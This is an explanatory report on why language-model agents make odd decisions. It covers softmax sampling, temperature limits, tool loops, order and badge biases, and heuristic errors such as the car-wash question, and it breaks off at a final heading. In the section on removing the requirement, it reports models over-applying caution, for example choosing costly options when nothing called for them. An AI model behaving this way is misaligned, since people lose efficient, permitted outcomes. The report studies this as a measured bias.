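# Why systems built on language models make strange decisions, and how to find the cause

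## How a language model comes to choose an option

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A developer can turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop and giving it tools, so that its text can place an order, change a price or send an email. Agents sometimes make strange decisions, such as stocking goods nobody asked for, selling at a loss or no longer honouring refunds. In this report, a decision is strange if it looks wrong to someone who knows the job, whether or not it proves to be wrong.

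The example here is an invented online shop that sells mugs, vases and other things for the house. Its owner has told an agent to raise profit. The agent can launch a candle line, cut customer support, raise prices or change nothing. A real agent could write anything, but limiting this one to four options keeps the arithmetic short.

### From context to a sampled token

The model chooses an option based on its context, which is all the text available to it at that point. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the developer reference page for sending requests to its Claude models, lists the main parts: a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, the messages so far, and a description of each tool. By default, the developer's software sends the whole history again with every request. If the owner mentions a fact on the phone and nobody types it in, it therefore has no influence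 on the choice. The context's maximum length, called the context window, is one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

The context can also include things the owner has forgotten about. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in auxiliary files, and strongly recommends auditing those files.

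From the context the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Suppose that each of the shop's options were a single token, with logits of 2.1 for the candle line, 1.8 for cutting support, 1.2 for raising prices and 0.3 for changing nothing. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one.

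| Option | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a candle line | 2.1 | 8.17 | 43% | 57% |
| Cut customer support | 1.8 | 6.05 | 32% | 32% |
| Raise prices | 1.2 | 3.32 | 18% | 9% |
| Change nothing | 0.3 | 1.35 | 7% | 2% |

The software then draws one token at random according to these weights. At temperature 1, with the same context each time, the agent launches candles in about 43 runs out of 100 and leaves the shop as it is in about 7.

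The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 10 to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged. A logit of 2.1 is therefore not a forecast of profit.

An accountant would calculate the expected profit or loss from each option. A first order of 400 candles costs £2,000. If the shop has a 30% chance of selling them all for £5,000 and a 70% chance of having to clear them for £500, the expected result is 0.3 × 5,000 + 0.7 × 500 − 2,000, a loss of £150. Cutting support saves £900 in wages but loses £1,200 in orders from customers who get no reply, a net loss of £300. Raising prices brings in an expected £400, and changing nothing brings in £0. The accountant would therefore raise prices, which the agent does in fewer than one run in five.

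Softmax converts scores, called logits, into probabilities without comparing what the options would earn. That comparison happens only if the model writes it out or the network does something equivalent internally while computing the logits. An internal comparison is possible, but nobody can tell from the chosen option alone whether it happened. A written comparison affects the choice only as part of the context, where it shifts the logits of whatever comes next, usually toward its conclusion.

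### When the model reasons first

The table leaves out the chain of thought, the reasoning text that most current models write before an answer or action. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says that Claude reasons before it starts its final answer, and that with "interleaved thinking" it also reasons about each tool result before the next step. In newer models the amount of reasoning varies from request to request. At lower effort settings the model may skip it on inputs that look easy, so a routine stock order could go through with no written reasoning.

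Sampling acts on every token of the chain, and by the time the model names an option there may be little chance left in the matter. Suppose that a chain ends by recommending candles, and that this lifts the candle line's logit to 9 while the other three sit at 2. Softmax then gives candles 99.7%. The randomness has moved upstream, into which chain the model happened to write:

P(option) = Σ P(chain) × P(option | chain), summed over all the chains the model might write

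When a model reasons before choosing, a word sampled early in its reasoning can greatly affect the choice. Reasoning that opens with what the shop might sell next could easily drift towards candles, while reasoning that opens with the wage bill could drift towards cutting support. For such a model, the percentages in the table are best read as the share of complete runs that end in each option.

A confident explanation in one run also doesn't show that the model would usually make the same choice. The reasoning may argue for candles without expressing any doubt, even when the model chooses something else in more than half of all runs.

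### Who can still set the temperature

A temperature of 0.5 divides the logits by 0.5, which doubles the gaps between them and makes the leading option more probable. As the temperature approaches zero, that option's probability approaches 1. An older version of Anthropic's API reference advised values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice work, and cautioned that even at 0.0 the results would not be fully deterministic.

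A lower temperature makes an agent more consistent, which people sometimes mistake for better judgement. If the agent ranks a bad option highest, lowering the temperature makes it choose that option more often. In the shop, at a temperature of 0.5, the chance that the agent picks the loss-making candle line rises from 43% to 57%, and the chance that it raises prices, the only option with a positive expected result, falls from 18% to 9%.

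Many reasoning models no longer let developers choose the temperature freely. OpenAI tells developers to leave it out of requests to its GPT-6 models unless reasoning effort is set to "none", an option that GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to Anthropic, any value other than the default returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can do so on Haiku 5.5, while the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values. According to AWS's page for Claude Fable 5.1, requests to that model must set the temperature to 1.0 or omit it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI does not let users change the temperature for its kimi-k2.6.

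Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. According to the developer Schmalbach's article on Google's migration guide, two later models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept requests that set a temperature but ignore the value. A shop owner who sets it to 0.2 on one of these models may believe that the agent has become steadier when the setting has had no effect.

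The top-k and top-p settings shorten the list of candidate tokens before the model picks one. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1, the shop's first three options add up to 93%. A top-p of 0.9 keeps those three and removes "Change nothing", so the agent can no longer leave the shop alone. Some models now restrict these settings as well.

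OpenAI has developers remove the options that return token probabilities, along with temperature, unless reasoning effort is "none". Someone investigating a strange decision by a real agent on such a model therefore couldn't see the figures in the table. The practical way to estimate them is to run the same decision many times and count how often the agent chooses each option.

### From text to an effect in the world

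So far the shop's agent has produced only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. According to Anthropic, that software is the developer's own application when the developer defines the tool.

The worked example in Anthropic's reference page shows how little information a model and the developer's code exchange. A user asks for the current level of the S&P 500 share index. The model returns the name of a tool, get_stock_price, and one input, the index's ticker symbol. The developer's code looks up the price and sends back the text "259.75 USD". The model has to continue from that text, which includes no date or source.

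In the shop, the request names an ordering tool and a quantity of 400 candles. The shop's software sends the order to a supplier, £2,000 leaves the account, and a line of confirmation is added to the context. Then the model runs again. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle in the company's own agent software, where the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats. On each pass the model makes a new decision in the same way, with a record of the earlier passes now in its context.

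The steps can overlap. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 models can continue reasoning or call more tools while the application is still running an earlier one, if the developer has enabled this. An agent built this way could order candles before it receives the answer to its question about warehouse space.

Sometimes the surrounding software rules out an option before the model writes a word. Developers can let the model decide whether to use a tool, or, on models that allow it, require it to use one. Under that requirement a shop agent whose only tools place orders, change prices and edit the staff rota cannot leave things as they are. The resulting candle order would look like bad judgement and would really be a setting. (Anthropic has removed forced tool use from Claude Opus 5.5, where such a request returns an error.)

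The same software is also the last place to stop a bad choice. A rule that holds any order above £500 for the owner's approval would catch the candle order, whatever led the agent to request it.

### Four kinds of strange decision

Suppose the owner finds that the agent has cut customer support. That decision alone does not show what went wrong, or whether anything did. It could have any of four causes, which call for different repairs.

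The agent may have made a poor choice given what it saw, cutting support even though both the £900 saved and the £1,200 lost were in its context. The fault then lies in how it got from the context to the choice. Perhaps its chain of thought never compared the two figures.

The £1,200 may instead have been missing from the accounts. They listed the wages, but nobody had ever recorded the orders that support staff rescue. The cut is reasonable on that evidence, and a careful clerk might have made it too. A different model may do no better, but adding a line for those orders to the accounts could change the decision.

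It is also possible that the agent had every fact but pursued the wrong goal. Suppose the owner told it to raise this month's profit. The cut saves money this month and loses orders in spring, so it follows the instruction without making the business healthier, which is what the owner meant.

The decision may be right. Perhaps nearly every message to support asks where a parcel is, and the courier's new tracking page now answers that. In that case, the cut would lose the shop almost no orders. The owner, who remembers writing to customers late into the evening, finds the cut appalling but would be mistaken, and reversing it would cost the shop £900 a month.

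Some cases are harder to classify because a fact was missing from the context but the agent could have looked it up. If the agent had a tool for reading the support inbox and never called it, it made a choice not to look, possibly a poor one. Operators can influence whether a model seeks missing information. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. For operators who want fewer questions, the guide supplies a prompt that tells the model to "bias towards action". Adding it to the system prompt will probably reduce interruptions, but it also seems likely to lead to more decisions based on incomplete facts. This second effect is an inference from the guide, not a test result.

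### Judging a decision by what was knowable

All of these should be judged by what the agent could have known when it chose, including what it could have quickly found out with its tools. People find this standard hard to keep to. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with how each had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. The students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected theirs.

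In the candle example, ordering the 400 candles was expected to make £550 less than raising prices, based on the figures available beforehand. It was still the worse choice of the two even if the shop sells all 400 and clears £3,000, which happens three times in ten and leads the owner to conclude that the agent is good at business. The owner could just as easily mistake a good decision for a bad one. If the agent raises prices and a competitor opens a week later with a half-price sale, the month goes badly even though raising prices was the best of the four options.

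An agent faces an uncertain market, as a human manager does, but when its choices are sampled, they also depend on chance. Another run from the same context might have raised prices or done nothing, so one good month is weak evidence for trusting the agent with the next one.

Outcomes are informative when the reviewer lacks some of the facts, as an owner reviewing an agent's work usually does. A warehouse full of unsold candles is a good reason to open the logs, because it may mean that something in the records was wrong or that the 30% was far too high. But before looking at the sales figures, the reviewer should recover the context as it stood when the order was placed and judge the order on that.

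## How the order and wording of options change the choice

The context that a reviewer recovers includes how the options were presented as well as the facts. One option comes first in the list, and one is labeled A. One may have a "best seller" badge, and one may be the default, which goes ahead if the agent picks nothing else. A plan can be described as a gain or as a way to avoid a loss. These features are usually irrelevant to what an option is worth to the shop, but they can still shift the logits.

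### The swap test

An investigator can check whether order affects the choice with a swap test, which presents the same options in every order and measures how often the choice follows position instead of content. Suppose the shop's agent must choose between two mug suppliers, Marsh and Ridley, and the owner runs the decision 100 times in each order.

| Order in the prompt | Runs that pick Marsh | Runs that pick Ridley |
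|---|---|---|
| Marsh first | 82 | 18 |
| Ridley first | 38 | 62 |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the agent clearly favours Marsh. In fact it favours whichever supplier comes first, and it also leans towards Marsh. Log-odds separate the two influences. With Marsh first, the log-odds of picking the first supplier are ln(82/18) = 1.52, and with Ridley first they are ln(62/38) = 0.49. First place helps a different supplier each time, so half the sum isolates the position and half the difference isolates the supplier:

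position bonus = (1.52 + 0.49) / 2 ≈ 1.0

preference for Marsh = (1.52 − 0.49) / 2 ≈ 0.5

Being listed first therefore affects the agent's choice about twice as much as everything it read about the two suppliers. Without the effect of order, the agent would pick Marsh in about 63 runs out of 100.

If the supplier listed first is always labelled A, the test cannot show whether the model tends to choose the first option or the letter A. Testing each supplier with each letter in each place takes four versions of the prompt. The shop's original four options can be listed in 24 orders, but four well-chosen orders are enough to put every option in every place once.

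Averaging over the orders gives a fairer estimate of what the agent prefers, but it doesn't change how the agent chooses. In daily use the agent sees the suppliers in only one order, and if the shop's software sorts them alphabetically, Marsh gets the bonus every time.

### Preferences read from logits

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used swapped pairs to test whether models have stable preferences. The study covered 12 models that answer without reasoning first. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies), and replied with a single token, A or B. For the seven open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, the researchers read the logits directly. For the five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they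 relied mainly on repeated sampling.

Their starting point is that softmax has exactly the form of a standard economic model of choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest total of utility plus random noise. The logits take the place of utility, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. The researchers then fitted a simple formula for the utility of a portfolio:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

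Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β is the weight that the model puts on risk.

The models handled the economic content well. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 gave it the higher probability. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, were rare. Every model was averse to risk, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. That range is wide enough to change decisions. For example, one portfolio might have a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, and another 16% and 40%. With Qwen 3 14B's β of 0.0033, the formula gives 6.7 for the first and 9.9 for the second, so the riskier portfolio scores higher. With Ministral 3 8B's β of 0.0114, it gives −1.4 and −5.1, so the safer one scores higher.

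Buchanan and Foster conclude that the choices support a utility interpretation within limits. One limit is sensitivity to wording. When they asked the same questions in more neutral language, for instance with "select" in place of "choose", Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. At that value the formula favours the riskier portfolio in the example above. The other models' estimates mostly changed less, but a risk attitude that depends on such a small edit is a weak basis for letting a model manage a budget.

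Most of the models also strongly favored one option because of its position or label. The researchers offered each model the same portfolio twice, once as A and once as B. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two, which scores 1 on the researchers' index, while putting all of it on one letter scores 0. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1.

The main text of the study plays this down, on the grounds that the bias shows only between identical portfolios, where it costs nothing. The study's appendix contradicts that. It reports how often the seven open-weight models picked the same slot in both orders:

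| Type of pair | Choices that followed the slot |
|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% |
| Equal utility by the model's own formula | 42% |

So position decided about one in seven real trade-offs. It matters most when the model's logits for the options are close, but the owner may still care which option is chosen. In the shop, the logit for candles is only 0.9 higher than the logit for raising prices, while the expected results differ by £550. If being listed first added 1.0 to an option's logit, listing the price rise first would put it ahead.

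Adding a third option can also change how a model chooses between the first two. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both originals on return and on risk, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. They measured the effect with an index that runs from 1, meaning no change, down towards 0. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4. On a single menu, a score of 0.12 would mean that the added portfolio had changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

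Asking for reasoning did not remove the position bonus. When four small models explained their thinking before they answered, the bonus grew in three and changed direction in the fourth. Dividing the bonus by the weight each model gives to expected return converts it to percentage points of return, which allows comparison between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points without reasoning and about 14 with it. For Gemma 2, it went from about 3 points to 8.

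Training improved Llama 3.1 8B's score on identical portfolios from 0.84 to about 0.99. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the model on a chosen risk attitude and penalized it for treating a pair differently when the order was swapped.

### Badges and order in an online shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that browse a website, a very different task from answering portfolio questions with one letter. The researchers built software that edits the pages of a mock online shop before the agent reads them. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs, wrote out its thinking before each step, and had to put the better product in the cart. The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products in each version of the experiment, with ten short messages that could appear under a product's title. They ran more than 80,000 trials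 in total.

In the original pairs, the two products had similar but not identical prices and customer ratings. The researchers repeated the experiment on pairs with equal ratings, and again after also making the prices equal. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's chance of buying a product changed when it viewed that product first, or when the product carried one of the messages.

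| Chooser | Viewed first, original pairs | Viewed first, equal rating and price | Message, original pairs | Message, equal rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −47.4 | +31.2 | +55.8 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −5.1 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −4.1 | +7.7 | +48.4 |
| People | +4.0 | – | +9.9 | – |

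GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the product shown first, and nothing else about the products made much difference. Most of the other models tended to choose the second product when the ratings were equal. Position bias can therefore help either the first or the second product, and an investigator can't correct for it without measuring it in the particular model.

The most effective message claimed that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, an American review site. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and "This product is a best seller!" came next. Some of these messages could reasonably affect a choice, since two products for the price of one is a better deal and a real expert recommendation is some evidence of quality. But the agents in this experiment had no evidence for the claims except the page itself, which on a real site the seller may well have written.

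Cherep and colleagues also count strong reactions to ratings and prices as biases, but their case here is weaker. Once ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick was 93 points more likely to buy the cheaper product, which is what most shoppers would want from an assistant. More worryingly, the size of the price difference hardly mattered. Even a price twice as high had only a modest effect, which suggests that the agents applied something close to a rule ("take the cheaper one") without weighing how much cheaper it was.

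Thirty people faced the same choices as the agents in the original pairs, 1,500 in all. Cherep and colleagues say that the agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension. Ratings shifted people's choices by 5 points and most models' choices by more than 30. But the results for the messages are mixed. Only eight of the 17 models reacted more strongly than people, whose choices shifted by 9.9 points, and o3 reacted less strongly. The effects of around 50 points come from the pairs with equal ratings and prices, which the human participants never saw.

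In a follow-up with six models, the messages had almost no effect when the agent was told in one sentence that the user distrusts expert recommendations. If told instead that the user values them highly, the agent followed the message almost every time, with little regard for price or rating. An owner who adds "we like well-reviewed suppliers" to the system prompt may therefore get an agent that chooses almost entirely by reviews.

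### What reasoning models change

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a sharp division between models trained to reason and ordinary conversational models. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States a choice between two gambles. They varied their order, what explanation the models had to give, and whether the sums were winnings or losses. Each model answered each version ten times.

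The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made nearly the same choices in either order, and their choices closely followed expected payoffs. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their choices considerably when the order changed and when gains were switched with losses. People were closer to the reasoning models in how they responded to these two changes, even though their choices had little to do with expected payoff.

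Part of the framing effect that Ge and colleagues measure for gains and losses may be ordinary caution. In one pair of questions, the first offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and the second offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. A chooser that maximizes expected value gambles in the first, because the gamble is worth 4,000 on average, and takes the certain loss in the second. Ge and colleagues score a chooser as consistent if its choice reverses in this way. But a cautious person could sensibly take the certain option both times, and would score zero on this pair. The two questions also describe different outcomes, not the same outcome in different words.

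The researchers also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, much as a shop's agent might see a sales log instead of a forecast. The conversational models' choices changed a lot, while those of the leading reasoning models changed only moderately. Some change is reasonable, since a list of 20 results can't distinguish a 33% chance from a 34% chance, the odds in one of the pairs.

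Writing out an explanation did not make conversational models choose like reasoning models. A one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the expected-payoff choice, but a request for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. Comparisons between sibling models suggest that the difference comes from training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational group, while its sibling trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning group. A training effect would fit the shopping experiment, where every agent wrote down its thinking and many were still influenced by the order or the badge. But the gambling study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it can't show how far the division between the two groups extends.

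### Ties and random choices

Reasoning removes less of the order effect when the options are equally good. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two actions at the same time. One player, called Row, earns more if the actions match, and the other earns more if they differ. A predictable player is easy to beat, so in the basic version each player should choose at random, with equal probability for each action.

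With reasoning on, Gemma 4 playing Row chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies. The three proprietary models did so in at least 348 of 360. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so across all the prompts the models chose each action about half the time, which looks like perfect play. The apparent randomness disappeared when he separated the two halves.

When Foster quadrupled Row's prize for matching on one of the actions, the order of the options mattered much less, because the models now had a reason to prefer one action. They picked the action with the bigger prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies, as did 96% of the people in the earlier experiment from which Foster took the game. Row should still have chosen at random, since an opponent who expects the popular action can avoid matching it.

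The options' labels also affected the choice, at least when the models answered without reasoning. In that setting, Nemotron 3.5 chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

On this evidence, order effects shrink in reasoning models when the payoffs distinguish the options, but persist in 2026 when they don't. GPT-5 and o3, which both reason before they answer, reacted strongly to badges when products were otherwise equal. The shopping experiment only tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show whether current models still react this way.

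Foster also removed the opponent and told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. None of them did this reliably. Showing a model its previous choices did not solve the problem.

A language model draws every token at random, but to pick one of two letters two-thirds of the time, it must reach its final token with a logit gap of about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2) between them. If its reasoning has already settled on the likelier letter, the model will output that letter nearly every time. An agent told to inspect one refund in ten at random could therefore easily inspect none.

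A tool that returns a random number brought the models' choices much closer to the stated probabilities. In the shop, the simplest fix is to let ordinary software pick the refunds. Foster found that an opponent could still exploit most of the models in the game itself, even when they had the tool.

### Permitted moves and good moves

Developers often try to prevent strange decisions by giving the model a numbered list of permitted actions. In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) tested this method with small, cheap models. He wrote a new two-player strategy game so that no model could have seen it in training, and he recorded his predictions before the test games. If a model gave an illegal answer, the game applied a default and ended the model's turn.

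Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B made invalid moves about 98% of the time when they answered in free text, and none when they had to pick from the list of legal moves. Lucca had predicted that, with the list, they would beat a player that chose legal moves at random. But Llama won 10% of its 50 games against that player and lost 74%, and Ministral won 2% and lost 94%. Both lost every game to a program that followed a short list of fixed priorities.

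The models tended to end their turns early, with units idle and money unspent. "End turn" was always the last item on the list, so its position may have been the cause. To test this, Lucca shuffled the list at every decision and replayed the games with two models on his own computer. He found a bias towards the top of the list. The local copy of Llama picked the first item in 62% of its decisions, where an even spread would have given 22%. With the list shuffled, both models ended their turns more often.

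With shuffling, Llama's win rate against the random player rose from 4% to 18%, while that of the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 30% to 22%. With 50 games in each condition, either change could be due to chance, although shuffling may still help Llama modestly. Lucca tested no frontier model, so the results may not carry over to stronger agents. The swap found a real bias in the small models he tested, but that bias does not account for most of their bad play.

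## When a familiar answer displaces the right one

The small models in Lucca's game still didn't play well after the list of moves was shuffled. Even when the order of the options doesn't affect its choice, a model can choose badly because it gives the usual answer to that kind of question without checking whether it fits the case at hand.

### What training on text rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model therefore keeps its penalty low by giving high probability to whatever usually follows such a passage. Sound judgement also requires comparing the usual answer with the facts of the case.

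Training rewards that step, but often only slightly. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 questions about whether to walk or drive to a place nearby. In 990 of them, somebody is buying bread or getting a haircut, and the next word is "walk". In the other 10, the car itself has to get there, and the next word is "drive".

| What the model has learned | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Nothing (50% for each answer) | 0.693 |
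| "Nearby means walk" (99% for walking, every time) | 0.056 |
| To check whether the car has to be there | 0 |

The rule of thumb removes about 92% of the penalty. Checking the errand would remove only the remaining 8%, and the model would have to learn to do it from ten examples in a thousand. These figures are invented. Later training on whole answers can strengthen or weaken such a rule.

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, explains real errors similarly. On brainteasers with an unstated physical requirement, models averaged 40%. Tang argues that they had learned from many examples that walking is sensible for short trips, but failed to apply what they had also learned about cars. This is a reasonable guess, but the benchmark scored answers without tracing them to training text.

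### The car-wash question

The best-known question of this type spread across social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the question to each model for Opper, a company whose gateway connects developers to many models. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose walking. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five chose driving every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose driving seven times out of ten, and 33 models never chose it.

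Some of the correct answers were luck. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving in the single run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose walking.

Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose driving. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person. But the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly once, while GPT-5's is the share of its runs that were correct. A person who notices that the car has to be there would probably notice it again the next day. Ten runs are also too few to tell a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time.

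The question is arguably ambiguous because it doesn't specify where the car is. If the car is already at the car wash, its owner should walk. The mention of driving makes that reading unlikely, but some of the 28.5% of people who chose walking may have had it in mind. They had two buttons and no space to explain. The models' wrong answers did include explanations, which were based on the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment, not on the car being somewhere else.

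### Distance against the errand

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the distance and the errand each affect the answer. They have revised the study heavily since releasing it in March 2026, and some of its best-known figures are weaker in the revision.

They used seven open-weight models and read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly, without letting the model write any reasoning. Their score is the log-odds of walking:

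s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question when the car wash was 100 metres away. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to 1).

The researchers then replaced either the distance or the errand and measured how much the score changed. The original version of the paper reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the errand. That range comes from replacing each phrase with one that implies the opposite, so the distance became "100km away" and the car wash became buying a coffee. The two changes are hard to compare because 100 km is an extreme distance, whereas buying a coffee favours walking, which the models already preferred. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio for the same six models fell to between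 1.2 and 19. Li and colleagues now treat the comparison as qualitative.

Their stronger evidence comes from changing only the distance. They asked the car-wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 km, and asked a similar question about going out for coffee. A model that accounted for the requirement would choose driving to the car wash at every distance. The table gives the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred driving.

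| Model | Going for coffee | Washing the car |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B favoured walking to a car wash even when it was a kilometre away. Every model switched to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash than for the coffee, but the change of errand only lowered the score for walking by a roughly constant amount across distances, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. On short trips, the score was usually high enough to favour walking even after this reduction.

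GPT-OSS-120B was right at every distance, but its score followed the same pattern. It had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a small reduction in that preference was enough to make it choose driving. When it wrote out a reason in Wunderlich's test, it chose driving only once in ten runs. The two tests also differed in phrasing and distance, so the written reasoning may not be what changed its answer. Either way, a correct answer in one format is poor evidence that a model has taken the requirement into account.

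### From one question to 500

To find out whether the problem goes beyond car washes, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 prompts about everyday choices. Each main scenario has an option with a tempting feature, such as a short distance, a low price, a quick method or a promising name, and an unstated requirement that rules that option out. For example, nobody can carry a sofa home on foot, and a petrol station may not repair tyres. The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 14 models, and another model graded the answers.

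On the 142 main scenarios, the models were right 84% of the time on average. They averaged only 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of requirement. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the same misleading cue, accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest version to 84% with the weakest.

Those figures are far better than the study's first headline result. According to its original project page, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.6%. That score counted a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right, which penalizes occasional mistakes heavily. If a model answers correctly nine times out of ten, and each run is independent, it gets all ten right on only 35% of prompts. The 74.6% also covers all 500 prompts, including many in which the tempting option was the correct one. On the main scenarios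 alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro got all ten answers right on 84.5% of prompts.

The strict rule is still useful to someone who will run an agent thousands of times and needs every run to be right. But it is a misleading measure of reasoning, because its results depend on both the model's grasp of the requirement and the randomness of sampling. Li and colleagues have moved it to an appendix.

A hint raised scores by 15.3 percentage points on average, according to the project page, which presents the gain as a sign that the models already had the knowledge. But some hints changed the question. The most explicit version of the car-wash question says the car is parked at home and asks how to get it to the car wash, which nearly reveals the answer.

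### Removing the requirement

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash test without considering where the car is. To detect this, Li and colleagues also wrote versions without the hidden requirement. In one, the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, so walking is fine. Under the strict rule, 12 of the 14 models did worse on these versions. Llama 4 Scout had the largest drop, at 38.5 points.

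The drop suggests that many models were cautious by default, but the first benchmark could not establish this. Its paired prompts differed by about ten words on average, so another difference in wording, rather than the requirement, could have changed the answer.

In July 2026 the researchers ran a better-controlled test, CORE-100, on ten models. It contains 100 pairs of scenarios, and the two versions in each pair differ by a very small edit. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people rated every version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the best option in each version. This also answers the objection about ambiguity, at least for these 100 pairs.

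The study measured how often each model chose the cautious option when the requirement applied and how often it did so when the requirement was absent. It calls the difference selectivity. A model that always or never chooses the cautious option scores zero.

| Chooser | Cautious option, requirement applies | Cautious option, requirement absent | Selectivity, in points | Correct when an object must be at the destination |
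|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 | – |

The best models rarely miss a requirement in these scenarios. Most of their errors come from acting on requirements that do not apply. Claude Opus 4.6 got every main scenario right but was too cautious in 18% of its answers to the altered versions. In the shop, an agent making this mistake might pay for a specialist courier to deliver tea towels because vases need one.

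But the car-wash failure still occurs. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The human score is probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not among the original 14 models, has the highest selectivity of the ten and matches the raters. The ten include no GPT-6 model and no Claude model later than Opus 4.6, so the results can't show how the newest systems perform. The famous car-wash question may also be in newer models' training data, so asking them only that question would reveal little. Comparing their answers to versions with and without the requirement would still be informative.

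### Prompts that appear to fix it

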